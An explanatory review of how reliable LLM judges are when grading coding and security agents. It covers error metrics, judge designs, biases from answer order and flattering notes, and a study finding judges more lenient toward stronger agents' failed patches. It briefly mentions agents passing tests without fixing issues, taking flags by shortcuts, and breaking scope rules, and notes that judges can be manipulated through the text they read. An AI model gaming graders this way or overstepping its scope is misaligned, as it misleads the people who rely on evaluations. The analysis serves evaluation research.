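# LLM judges for coding and security agents: how reliable they are and how their errors change benchmark results

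## What is being graded, and how grader error is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another AI system. The practice is recent in software engineering. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies that used such a judge, of which one was from 2023, 15 were from 2024 and 26 were from 2025 up to August. People now also use judges to grade coding and security agents, and act on the verdicts. According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), teams increasingly decide whether to ship a new version of an agent by comparing it with the old one using an automatic evaluator, most often another language model. When the evaluator accepts bad work or rejects good work, those errors affect the agent's score.

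An agent is a language model running inside a program, the scaffold, that gives it tools. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop. The model writes a response that contains an action, such as a shell command. The scaffold executes the command and returns the output, which goes into the model's memory. The loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. The trajectory is the full record of these steps, including every tool call and its result. A coding agent usually ends with a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove from a codebase and the lines to add.

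A grader is anything that gives a verdict on this work, whether a test suite, a human reviewer or a model. A judge is a grader that is a language model. It may read the patch, the trajectory, or both.

### Grading by tests and by flags

The standard way to grade a patch is to run it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built from real issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request (a proposed code change) that the project's maintainers had merged. The agent receives the issue text and the codebase as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its patch.

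Those tests come in two groups. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether a patch has broken something else. Every task has at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test, and the median task has 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a simple example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The FAIL_TO_PASS test calls `kernS` on that input and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`. A patch can fix the function in any way, as long as this call works and the older tests still pass.

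To grade a submission, a script resets the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the script tries to repair its formatting, and if that also fails, the task scores zero. Once the patch applies, the script checks the log and counts the task as resolved only if every test on the two lists passed. A test missing from the log counts as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that an agent resolves. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks an existing feature scores zero.

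SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, uses the same procedure on 500 tasks that passed screening by professional developers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that an agent can still pass 5.3% of these tasks without fixing the issue.

Security benchmarks often use an even simpler grading method, string comparison. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a competitor has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to obtain a secret string, the flag. Zhang and colleagues took 40 such challenges from professional-level competitions. In one of them, MOTP, the agent faces a web login that asks for one-time passwords. The files it receives expose a username and password and contain a type-checking bug that lets an attacker bypass the one-time password. The agent's copy of the files has a dummy flag, while the real one,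 `hkcert22{mistakes-off-the-page}`, is on the server. The agent scores 1 if it submits the real flag and 0 otherwise.

### Why use a judge instead

Both methods require someone to set them up first. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests. Only 11,407 of them had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the tests, and only 2,294 of those passed checks that the code installed and the tests behaved as they should. The team also had to work out by hand which Python version and dependencies each release of each project needed. Most everyday programming work has no such setup. Human review is the obvious substitute, but it is slow and expensive. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialist knowledge it takes.

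An LLM judge needs only a prompt. As He and colleagues define it, the judge takes the item to be graded, a set of criteria, a choice between scoring items singly and comparing them, and optionally a reference solution. It returns a score, a ranking or a pick, sometimes with an explanation. According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), grading patches by running code requires a sandbox for each task and may give a sparse or brittle signal, whereas grading without execution is easier to run but can be less reliable and can respond to style rather than function. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes similar problems with noisy test suites and sparse signals in training coding agents, and proposes a model-based score as a finer-grained reward.

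Besides cost, another reason to use judges is that some qualities of code do not show up when it runs. A test suite can establish that a function returns the right value, but it is poorly suited to assessing whether the next developer will be able to maintain the function. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked project maintainers to review agent-written patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and found that they would not have merged roughly half of them. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would.

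Flag checks are similarly limited because a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. The agent may have exploited the target, read a flag that somebody left exposed, remembered a published solution, or guessed. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) used two judge models to trace 1,435 attempts and could confirm a real exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark.

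Rule-following raises the same difficulty, because an agent can complete its task while breaking its instructions. *ScopeBench* (2026) tells agents which systems they may touch. A mechanical check catches agents that submit a flag proving a violation. A judge then searches the remaining trajectories for tool calls that crossed the boundary, and must cite the call and the clause it broke. The judge can add violations to the mechanical count but cannot remove any, which limits the harm a lenient judge can do.

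A flag check also cannot separate one model from another when every agent scores zero. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, saw no agent capture the final flag in preliminary runs on their ten challenges. They split each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or obtaining a first shell on the target, and had a model decide from the logs which checkpoints a run had reached. The best agent averaged 35%. Cybench also gives partial credit, but it asks the agent questions with fixed answers, such as "Which file contains the account credentials?", which a string comparison can mark.

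### Counting a judge's errors

To measure a judge's error, evaluators compare its verdict on each output with a reference label, a second verdict that they treat as correct. The label may come from test execution, a captured flag or human experts. Li calls test outcomes "reference standards, not ground truth", and the same caution applies to every figure below, because each measures disagreement with a reference that has errors of its own.

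In an invented example, an agent submits 100 patches, one for each of 100 tasks. According to the reference labels, 60 are correct and 40 are incorrect. A judge reads all 100 and accepts 70.

| | Correct patches | Incorrect patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 54 (true positives) | 16 (false positives) | 70 |
| Judge rejects | 6 (false negatives) | 24 (true negatives) | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

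All the usual measures come out of these four cells.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | share of correct patches that the judge accepts | 54/60 = 0.90 |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | share of correct patches that the judge rejects, or 1 − TPR | 6/60 = 0.10 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of incorrect patches that the judge accepts | 16/40 = 0.40 |
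| Youden index (J) | TPR − FPR | 0.50 |
| Precision | share of accepted patches that are correct | 54/70 = 77% |
| Raw agreement | share of patches on which judge and reference agree | 78/100 = 78% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible | 0.52 |
| Judged rate | share of patches that the judge accepts | 70% |
| Resolve rate | share of patches that are correct | 60% |

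TPR is computed over good patches and FPR over bad ones, and both are easy to confuse with precision, which is computed over accepted patches. An FPR of 0.40 means that the judge accepts 40% of bad patches. Here, 16 of the 70 accepted patches are bad, or 23%. "Positive" in this example means acceptance. In a benchmark such as *ScopeBench*, where the judge looks for violations, a positive verdict means that the judge reported a violation, and a false positive is a run wrongly flagged as a violation.

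The Youden index (J) combines the first and third rows into one number by subtracting an incorrect patch's chance of acceptance from a correct patch's. A judge that accepts everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so its J is 0. A judge that flips a coin also gets 0, and only a judge that makes no mistakes gets 1.

Kappa starts from the observation that two graders will agree on a good many patches by luck. Suppose the judge had handed out its 70 acceptances at random. On average it would have accepted 42 of the 60 correct patches and rejected 12 of the 40 incorrect ones, and so agreed with the reference on 54. Chance agreement is therefore 54%. The real judge reached 78%, a gain of 24 points where a perfect one would have gained 46, and 24/46 is about 0.52. In general:

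kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement can be large. A judge that accepted all 100 patches without reading them would agree with the reference 60% of the time if 60 were correct and 90% of the time if 90 were, but its kappa would be 0 in both cases. Li reports that two human experts who labelled the same 84 web-agent trajectories agreed on 89.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.78.

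### What raw agreement leaves out

The judge in the example agrees with the reference on 78 patches and disagrees on 22, the sum of 16 false acceptances and 6 false rejections. The error in the benchmark score is the difference between those two counts, because each correct patch that the judge wrongly rejects cancels one incorrect patch that it wrongly accepts. The score is therefore 70% instead of 60%, which is 10 points too high.

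It follows that raw agreement puts a ceiling on the error in the score and settles neither its size nor its direction. Here are four judges on the same 100 patches, each with 22 mistakes:

| False acceptances | False rejections | Raw agreement | Kappa | Judged rate (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 78% | 0.50 | 82% |
| 16 | 6 | 78% | 0.52 | 70% |
| 11 | 11 | 78% | 0.54 | 60% |
| 0 | 22 | 78% | 0.58 | 38% |

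Kappa is a poor guide here to the error in a judge's score. It varies by less than 0.1 across the judges while the judged rate varies by 44 points, and it is highest for the judge whose score is 22 points too low. The third judge's score is exactly right, but 11 of the 60 patches it accepts are wrong, so it would work for reporting a resolve rate but would be a bad choice for deciding which patches to merge.

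Papers often report raw agreement. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary desktop software, compares two automatic graders with human annotators on 120 runs. A hard-coded checker matched the human verdict on 113 of them and a model judge on 95. The number of matches alone doesn't determine how far the judge would shift an agent's success rate, because that also depends on the direction of the errors. The rate would be off by almost 21 points if all 25 disagreements went the same way, but by less than one point if they split 13 to 12.

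Agreement also depends on which agent is being graded. If the same judge, with its TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.40, grades a weaker agent that gets 20 patches out of 100 right, it accepts 18 correct patches and 32 incorrect ones. Raw agreement drops to 66%, kappa to 0.32 and precision to 36%. Differences of this size between agents are common. Li compared 35 public submissions on the same 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and their test-based resolve rates ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%. Agreement or precision measured on one agent is therefore a poor guide to the same judge's performance on another. TPR is calculated only from correct patches and FPR only from incorrect ones, so they carry over better, provided the judge treats the two agents' patches alike. Together with the true resolve rate, they determine the judged rate.

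## What a model judge sees, how it decides and what shifts its verdict

A judge's TPR and FPR describe one model working from one prompt. The same patch may get a different verdict if developers change the model, the wording of the prompt or the material in the prompt. Developers use several judge designs.

### Judging one patch at a time

The simplest judge gets only an issue and a patch. Li used this design on the 35 coding-agent submissions. The prompt contains the repository name, the issue text and the patch, and instructs the model to review them as an expert software engineer. A patch counts as resolving the issue if it fixes the problem in the way the maintainers would expect, the tests for the issue would pass, and existing features would keep working. The model writes two to five sentences of reasoning, then a verdict of RESOLVED or NOT_RESOLVED, then a probability that the patch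 resolves the issue.

This judge has to predict the result of tests it can't see, and it sees very little of the codebase. If a patch calls a helper function defined in another file, the judge has to guess what the function does from its name.

Another design gives the judge the reference fix and the tests. Li used one to look for errors in the test results. GPT-5.5 reviewed 489 patches, and for each it received the issue, the maintainers' fix, their changes to the tests, a list of the tests that had to pass, and the agent's patch. It did not receive the test result or the verdicts of the patch-only judges. It disagreed with the test result on 4 of the 139 patches where the tests and all three patch-only judges had agreed, and on 127 (36%) of the 350 where most of the patch-only judges had contradicted the tests.

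A judge that sees the fix and the tests can still disagree with the test results, and the error is sometimes in the judge's verdict and sometimes in the tests. The comparison can't show how much the extra material helped, because GPT-5.5 was a different model from the other three. The design also requires an issue that somebody has already fixed, so it can't be used for new work.

A rubric breaks the overall question into written criteria. The judge receives the rubric with the patch or trajectory and marks each criterion, and a fixed rule turns the marks into a score. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used a rubric of checkpoints for hacking challenges. A person or a model can write the criteria. Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, uses a rubric that the user supplies, while RM-R1 writes a new one for each item before judging it.

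*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Prometheus and RM-R1 on pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, where guessing would score 50%. Prometheus picked the correct program 57% of the time. The two sizes of RM-R1 scored 63.1% and 62.6%, while the general reasoning models they were trained from scored 64.7% and 67.7%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that RM-R1's training data contained too little code. If so, the result is evidence against that training but only weak evidence about rubrics in general.

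### Comparing two answers

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a task and two answers, labelled A and B, and says which is better. When the judge is a general-purpose model, Jiang and colleagues prompt it to write its own solution first, then compare both answers with that solution and pick one, with no option to declare a tie. The judge's solution takes the place of a reference fix, and earlier studies had found that writing one improves results. But if the judge makes a mistake in its solution, it may prefer the answer that contains the same mistake.

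Pairwise comparison helps choose between candidate patches, but it can't produce a resolve rate, because the judge has to pick one patch even if both are wrong. To estimate how many tasks an agent solved, an evaluator needs a separate verdict on each patch.

### Combining several judges

An ensemble merges the results of more than one judge or judging procedure. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) introduced SE-Jury, first called SWE-Judge, which assesses whether generated software, such as a function or a bug fix, is correct. SE-Jury has five evaluation strategies and selects the most suitable subset of them to use together.

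On average, SE-Jury's scores correlated with human judgments 5.9% to 183.8% more strongly than existing automatic metrics did. On code generation and program repair, it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages are relative, so they depend heavily on how weak the older metric was. For example, a rise in correlation from 0.20 to 0.57 would be a 185% improvement. Correlation also doesn't measure the true positive rate or false positive rate.

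A simpler ensemble takes a vote, which works when the judges make different mistakes. Li had four models judge customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated conversations. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations, while GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the successful ones. When at least three of the four judges had to accept a conversation, the judged gap between the two agents came within 2.7 points of the true gap on airline tasks and 0.5 points on retail tasks. But counting a two-to-two split as an acceptance overstated the retail gap by 8.3 points.

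Majority voting did not help on SWE-bench, where all three available judges tended to be too generous. For pairs of agent versions, the difference in judged scores was off by an average of 3.8 points with a single judge and 4.3 points with a majority vote. Averaging the judges' stated probabilities reduced the error to 3.0 points.

### Judges that read trajectories or use tools

Some judges read the trajectory as well as the final result. Li's τ-bench judges received the company's policy and the entire conversation, including each tool call and its result, with long results cut to 4,000 characters. They had to check that the agent made every database change the user was entitled to and no others, gave correct information and followed the policy. The benchmark's own reward checks only the final state of the database, so a strict judge may reject a conversation that the reward counts as a success.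 Whether such a rejection is an error depends on what the evaluator wanted to measure.

A judge can also be an agent that chooses what to read. It runs in its own scaffold, with tools for opening files, searching the repository, looking up a step in the trajectory and sometimes running code. It gathers evidence over several steps before returning a verdict, and it can cite a particular file or tool call as support. Such a judge could open the other file and read the helper function. But each verdict takes many more model calls, and two runs on the same patch may open different files and reach different conclusions.

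Showing a judge more material can also mislead it. Li cites earlier work in which models that assessed code changes without running them relied on features of the trajectory, such as the agent's own reasoning. Li also warns that judges that can see the trajectory or run code may make different errors from the judges in his study, which saw only the patch. A false positive rate measured on one judge design therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

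### How often judges pick the correct program

In early 2025, He and colleagues pointed out that most tests of software judges used only a few hundred samples, and that nobody had thoroughly studied the judges' biases. Jiang and colleagues built a much larger test of 5,352 pairs. The underlying problems come from programming competitions, and each pair falls into one of three tasks:

- In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge sees a problem and two programs.
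- In code repair (2,409 pairs), it also sees a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two attempted fixes.
- In unit-test generation (840 pairs), it sees a problem and two test cases, and has to say which one gives the right expected output.

For the first two tasks, a program was correct if it passed every unit test for the problem. For the third, the researchers compared the expected output with the known answer. They showed every pair to the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. These are some of the 26 judges:

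| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |

The top four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The two non-reasoning models did little better than guessing. Self-Taught-70B was trained specifically to judge, yet Qwen3-8B beat it with about a ninth of the parameters.

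Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.9% of the easy code-generation pairs right but only 62.2% of the hard ones. Some of that gap comes from how the researchers defined a hard pair, which was one that few of the strongest judges got right. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best would probably score higher. But newer models still make many mistakes on repository patches. Li's three judges accepted a median of 40% to 66% of an agent's failed patches.

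Reversing the order of the two answers changed a judge's accuracy by as much as 14%. On all three tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B preferred whichever answer came second. Qwen3-32B did better when the correct answer came first on code generation and second on code repair. Order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least.

**Authorship.** Judges' accuracy also varied with which model wrote the code. Across 12 judges, it averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this gap may come from the problems, because each model's pairs cover only problems for which it wrote both a correct and an incorrect program. But judges also differed in which model's code they judged relatively well. QwQ did much better on Claude's programs, while RM-R1-32B did relatively well on Gemini's. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style or formatting may have influenced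 the verdicts, which would matter when a judge compares two agents that write in different styles.

Ten judges also scored each program separately from 1 to 5, and the program with the higher score counted as the judge's choice. The judges gave both programs the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. QwQ chose the right program in 46% of pairs, chose the wrong one in 7%, and tied on the remaining 47%. If a coin flip had settled the ties, QwQ would have been right about 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it compared the two programs directly. Ties therefore account for most of the drop from 77% to 46%, and the rest is a real loss in accuracy.

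That result is a problem for benchmarks, which need a verdict on each patch. If a judge gives a correct and an incorrect program the same score, it will accept both or reject both, wherever the evaluator sets the pass threshold. However, rating code on a five-point scale is different from saying whether it works, and the experiment did not test asking the judge that directly.

**Comments and explanations.** A coding model often returns an explanation with its program, and the program usually contains comments. Across 12 judges, average accuracy was 71.4% when they saw the whole response, 70.3% when they saw only the code with its comments, and 69.3% when they saw only the code without comments. Jiang and colleagues recommend giving the judge the whole response, but the average differences are only about one point each, and the effect varied by judge. QwQ and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better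 without comments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the commented code alone.

Comments can also mislead judges. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges on code with changed variable names and misleading comments. All the models were sensitive to these changes, even though the code was still just as correct, since variable names and comments don't affect what a program does when it runs.

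### Notes that describe an answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested twelve possible biases using the same pairs of answers as Jiang and colleagues. One was the order of the answers. For the other eleven, they added a short note to the prompt that described answer A one way and, in nearly every case, answer B another way. One note described A as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and B as the original draft. The code stayed the same, so the notes had no bearing on whether it worked.

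The notes always applied the special description to A, the first answer. The researchers measured accuracy separately for pairs with the correct answer first and pairs with it second. If a note makes a judge favour A, accuracy will rise when the correct answer is first and fall when it is second. The table gives the results for code generation from two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen3-4B. The top row shows accuracy without a note, and the other rows show changes in percentage points.

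| How the note described answer A | Coder-3B, A correct | Coder-3B, B correct | Qwen3-4B, A correct | Qwen3-4B, B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note (accuracy) | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Sentiment: confident, constructive tone | +31.6 | −35.8 | +8.9 | −8.6 |
| Refined: an edited revision | +25.9 | −27.5 | +9.2 | −9.9 |
| Authority: follows an expert handbook | +17.1 | −20.4 | +4.2 | −3.7 |
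| Chain of thought: gives detailed reasoning | +12.8 | −12.6 | +6.9 | −5.6 |
| Model name: from a well-known model | +5.1 | −5.6 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Self-enhancement: from the judge's own model family | +2.6 | +2.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Bandwagon: 90% of developers preferred this style | −2.7 | +3.0 | −6.2 | +0.6 |
| Distraction: rich formatting and trivia | −6.3 | +6.2 | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| Final-only: focuses on the answer, with brief or noisy reasoning | −11.9 | +12.0 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
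| Diversity: "Group: minority groups" | −12.9 | +13.7 | −2.1 | +3.7 |
| Verbosity: extended and highly detailed | −30.6 | +27.8 | −9.9 | +4.8 |

The top row shows the order effect. Without any note, Coder-3B was about 17 points more accurate when the correct answer came first, and Qwen3-4B was about 8 points more accurate when it came second. Describing an answer as long made both models less likely to pick it, which is surprising because a common worry is that judges favour long answers.

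The notes changed how often the judge chose A much more than they changed its ability to tell good code from bad. Without a note, Qwen3-4B chose A 67.5% of the time when A was correct and 24.6% of the time when A was wrong. With the "refined" note, those figures rose to 76.7% and 34.5%. The gap between the two rates, which corresponds to the Youden index, barely changed, from 0.43 without the note to 0.42 with it.

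Even without a note, Coder-3B had almost no ability to tell whether A was correct. It chose A in 61% of the pairs where A was correct and 56% of those where A was wrong. With the sentiment note, it chose A more than 91% of the time in both cases. Its average accuracy over both orders only fell from 52.6% to 50.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at that average would have missed nearly all of the shift toward A.

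Swapping the order of the answers is the usual protection against order effects, but in practice it would not remove an effect like this, because a description would move with the answer it described. If only one agent's patches always came with a flattering label, the label would favour that agent in either position.

These numbers may not apply to stronger judges, because both models are small and Qwen3-4B returned a usable verdict in only about 44% of cases. Often it either kept writing until it reached the length limit or started solving the programming problem. Zhao and colleagues excluded those cases, so Qwen3-4B's accuracy figures cover only the pairs for which it returned a usable verdict.

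The second concerns a larger commercial judge that the study calls GPT. The researchers tested it only with the correct answer first. Its accuracy started at around 80%, and the largest reported effect was 16.5 points, from the distraction note on unit-test generation. But for all eleven notes on all three tasks, the overall changes reported for GPT match those for Qwen3-4B with the correct answer first to two decimal places. Two different models would be very unlikely to produce 33 identical changes. Unless the match can be explained, the GPT figures shouldn't count as independent evidence that larger models react in the same way.

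Judges that respond to irrelevant text are also open to deliberate manipulation by anyone who controls part of what they read.

### The agent's own account of its work

Coding agents usually finish with a message that summarises what they did and often claims success. A judge might see this message in ordinary use, unlike the notes in *Bias in the Loop*. Li predicted that showing it to a judge would increase false acceptance, and tested this in a randomised experiment.

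The experiment covered 21 agent configurations and 100 SWE-bench issues, which makes 2,100 combinations. Each patch went to the judges in three versions. The first contained only the issue and the patch. The second added the agent's own final message. The third was a placebo, which instead added a message that the same agent had written about a different issue. If any extra text from the agent made judges more lenient, the placebo would too. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol each scored every version once, in random order, for a total of 18,900 requests.

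The predicted increase did not appear. About 820 of the patches had failed their tests, and adding the agent's message changed the rate at which judges accepted them as follows:

| Judge | Change in false acceptance (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 |

The placebo made no detectable difference either, and acceptance of correct patches fell by less than half a point for each judge. The intervals make an average rise of more than about 3.5 points unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. An average can also hide differences between agents. For Gemini, the change ranged from −20 points for one agent to +11 for another, and a test for differences between agents gave p = 0.032. That was one of many exploratory comparisons, each based on few patches, so the result may well be due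 to chance. Li has kept the individual verdicts private, so other researchers can't yet recheck these results.

A single sentence about tone swung one judge in *Bias in the Loop* by more than 30 points, while a full message from the agent had no measurable effect in Li's experiment. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Li used much stronger models, and his judges assessed one patch at a time. The judges in *Bias in the Loop* had to choose between two answers, and a note praising one of them can easily tip a close choice. The notes also drew an explicit contrast, whereas a final message mostly repeats what the patch already shows. Neither study varied these factors separately. Li's result also applies only to a short closing message, and a judge that reads the whole trajectory sees far more of the agent's reasoning.

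### Asking the same judge twice

A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The patch-only version in Li's experiment repeated requests from earlier in the study, so it also tested repeatability. Gemini gave the same verdict both times on 92.4% of patches (kappa 0.80), GPT-6 Sol on 90.5% (0.80) and GPT-5 mini on 88.5% (0.69). In a later check on 100 patches, the three judges repeated 91, 87 and 86 of their verdicts. Some of the changes may be due to providers updating a model between requests.

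If a judge agrees with itself around 90% of the time, running it again on a benchmark of 250 tasks would change about 25 verdicts. Many of these changes would cancel out. If each were equally likely to go in either direction, the judged rate would typically move by about two percentage points, or five patches. That is small compared with the gap between a weak agent and a strong one, but successive versions of the same agent may differ by no more than that.

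Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this kind of noise, but it doesn't correct errors that the judge makes every time. High repeatability can be a sign of such errors. When Zhao and colleagues ran Coder-3B twice on the same code-generation pairs, it gave the same verdict 58.6% of the time without a note and 86.1% of the time with the sentiment note. It was more consistent with the note because it chose answer A almost every time, whether or not the code was correct.

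## Agreement between judges and test results on code patches

An evaluator can measure the size of a judge's consistent errors by giving it real patches with recorded test results and counting the disagreements. Li did this with three judges and 35 coding agents.

### Thirty-five agents on the same 250 issues

Li started with the 48 submissions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives a model only a command shell. He excluded 13, mostly because their public records lacked complete task-by-task results. The remaining 35 agents run different models, or the same model with different settings, on versions of the same scaffold. Li drew 250 issues at random from across the benchmark's repositories. For each of the 8,750 combinations of agent and issue, he took the patch that the benchmark had graded and its recorded test result.

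Four models judged each patch using the patch-only prompt from the previous section, which did not name the agent. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 patches because of a provider outage. Li left Claude out of the main analysis before reading any of the SWE-bench verdicts. Seven requests to Gemini also failed permanently, which left 8,743 patches with a verdict from all three remaining judges.

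Li then calculated each judge's error rates separately for each agent. The table shows the median agent and the range.

| Judge | Median FPR | Range of FPR across agents | Median FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

All three judges recognised most of the correct patches but did much worse on the incorrect ones. For a typical agent, Gemini and GPT-5 mini accepted about two-thirds of the patches that failed their tests. GPT-6 Sol was stricter, but it also rejected more than a fifth of the correct patches. The medians imply a Youden index of roughly 0.25 for Gemini, 0.21 for GPT-5 mini and 0.38 for GPT-6 Sol. On an even mix of correct and incorrect patches, judges with these error rates would be right 62%, 60% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

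Chance explains only a small part of these very wide ranges. The strongest agent failed about 56 of the 250 issues, so an FPR of 66% on those patches has a margin of error of about 12 points. Empty patches explain some of the low FPRs. All 271 empty patches failed the tests and every judge rejected all of them, so an agent that often submits nothing will have a low FPR. But the differences between agents remained after Li removed the empty patches.

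The agents also failed on different issues, and some issues may be harder to judge than others. To allow for this, Li compared only patches for the same issue with the same test result. He shuffled the verdicts among the agents within each group 9,999 times. If a judge treated all agents' patches alike, its real verdicts should have varied between agents about as much as the shuffled ones. For all three judges, they varied more than in any of the shuffles. Each judge's error rate therefore depended on which agent wrote the patch, which is called differential error.

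### Failed patches from stronger agents

The judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a stronger agent. Li measured this by comparing each agent with the others that failed the same issue. For example, if the judge accepted the agent's failed patch but only four of ten others, the agent's acceptance rate is 100% and the others' is 40%, a difference of +60 points. The average difference over all the issues that the agent failed shows whether the judge is unusually lenient towards it. The same calculation on correct patches shows whether the judge is unusually good at recognising the agent's successes. The second average minus the first shows how well the judge separates the agent's good patches from its bad ones, compared with how well it does so for other agents.

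Li then ranked the agents by resolve rate and checked how closely that ranking matched the rankings by leniency and by separation. A rank correlation of +1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table also includes a later test on agents that used another scaffold, OpenHands.

| Judge | Leniency on failures, mini-SWE-agent | Separation, mini-SWE-agent | Leniency on failures, OpenHands | Separation, OpenHands |
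|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.827 | −0.783 | +0.905 | −0.976 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.764 | −0.718 | +0.976 | −0.952 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.865 | −0.741 | +0.952 | −0.881 |
| Mean | +0.819 | −0.747 | +0.944 | −0.937 |

The judges were 21 to 26 points more lenient toward the stronger half of the mini-SWE-agent submissions than toward the weaker half, depending on the judge. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller. In an invented example, a judge's TPR rises from 85% for a weak agent to 92% for a strong one, while its FPR rises from 45% to 68%. Its Youden index then falls from 0.40 to 0.24, so the judge is worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones when the strong agent wrote them.

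Li predicted this capability gradient before reading the coding verdicts because he had seen a similar pattern in AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels. In that benchmark, 15 automatic evaluators graded four agents. All 15 accepted failures by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and failures by the weakest, Llama 3.3, less often. With only four agents, this pattern could be due to chance.

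Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the pattern across the 35 agents. When Li shuffled the verdicts and kept the test results fixed, the average correlation was close to zero, and none of the 200 shuffles came close to the observed correlation. Removing the empty patches lowered the mean correlation for leniency only from 0.82 to 0.78, and a separate check found that wrong test labels did not explain the pattern either.

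It is less clear why judges are more lenient toward stronger models. A strong model's failed patch may look competent because it edits the right function and follows the project's conventions, yet miss a case that only the tests reveal. A judge that sees only the patch has little besides its appearance to go on. However, Li did not alter any patches to test this explanation. The agents also differ in their settings and release dates, so the study shows that leniency is associated with capability, but not that capability causes it.

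After submitting the paper, Li repeated the analysis on eight public OpenHands submissions, using the same three judges and the same prompt. These agents resolved between 50% and 73% of the issues they were judged on. The gradient was even steeper than in the original analysis. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight resolve rates to the eight agents, only four give a mean correlation for leniency as strong as the observed one. Dropping any one agent left that correlation above 0.91.

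The follow-up makes it unlikely that the gradient is specific to one scaffold. It is weaker evidence about new tasks because Li reused the same 250 issues. He also knew the earlier result when he planned the follow-up, and the eight submissions differ in model, date and computing budget all at once.

### Failures on issues that most agents solve

Li also expected judges to accept more failures on issues that many other agents had solved, because a failed patch for a solvable issue might be a near miss, which should be hard to recognize as a failure. AgentRewardBench gave some support for this. Its model-based evaluators accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved.

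The opposite happened on SWE-bench. Comparing an issue that no other agent solved with one that every other agent solved, the estimated FPR was 48 points lower for Gemini, 38 for GPT-5 mini and 39 for GPT-6 Sol. Allowing for differences between agents and between repositories roughly halved these drops, to between 20 and 24 points.

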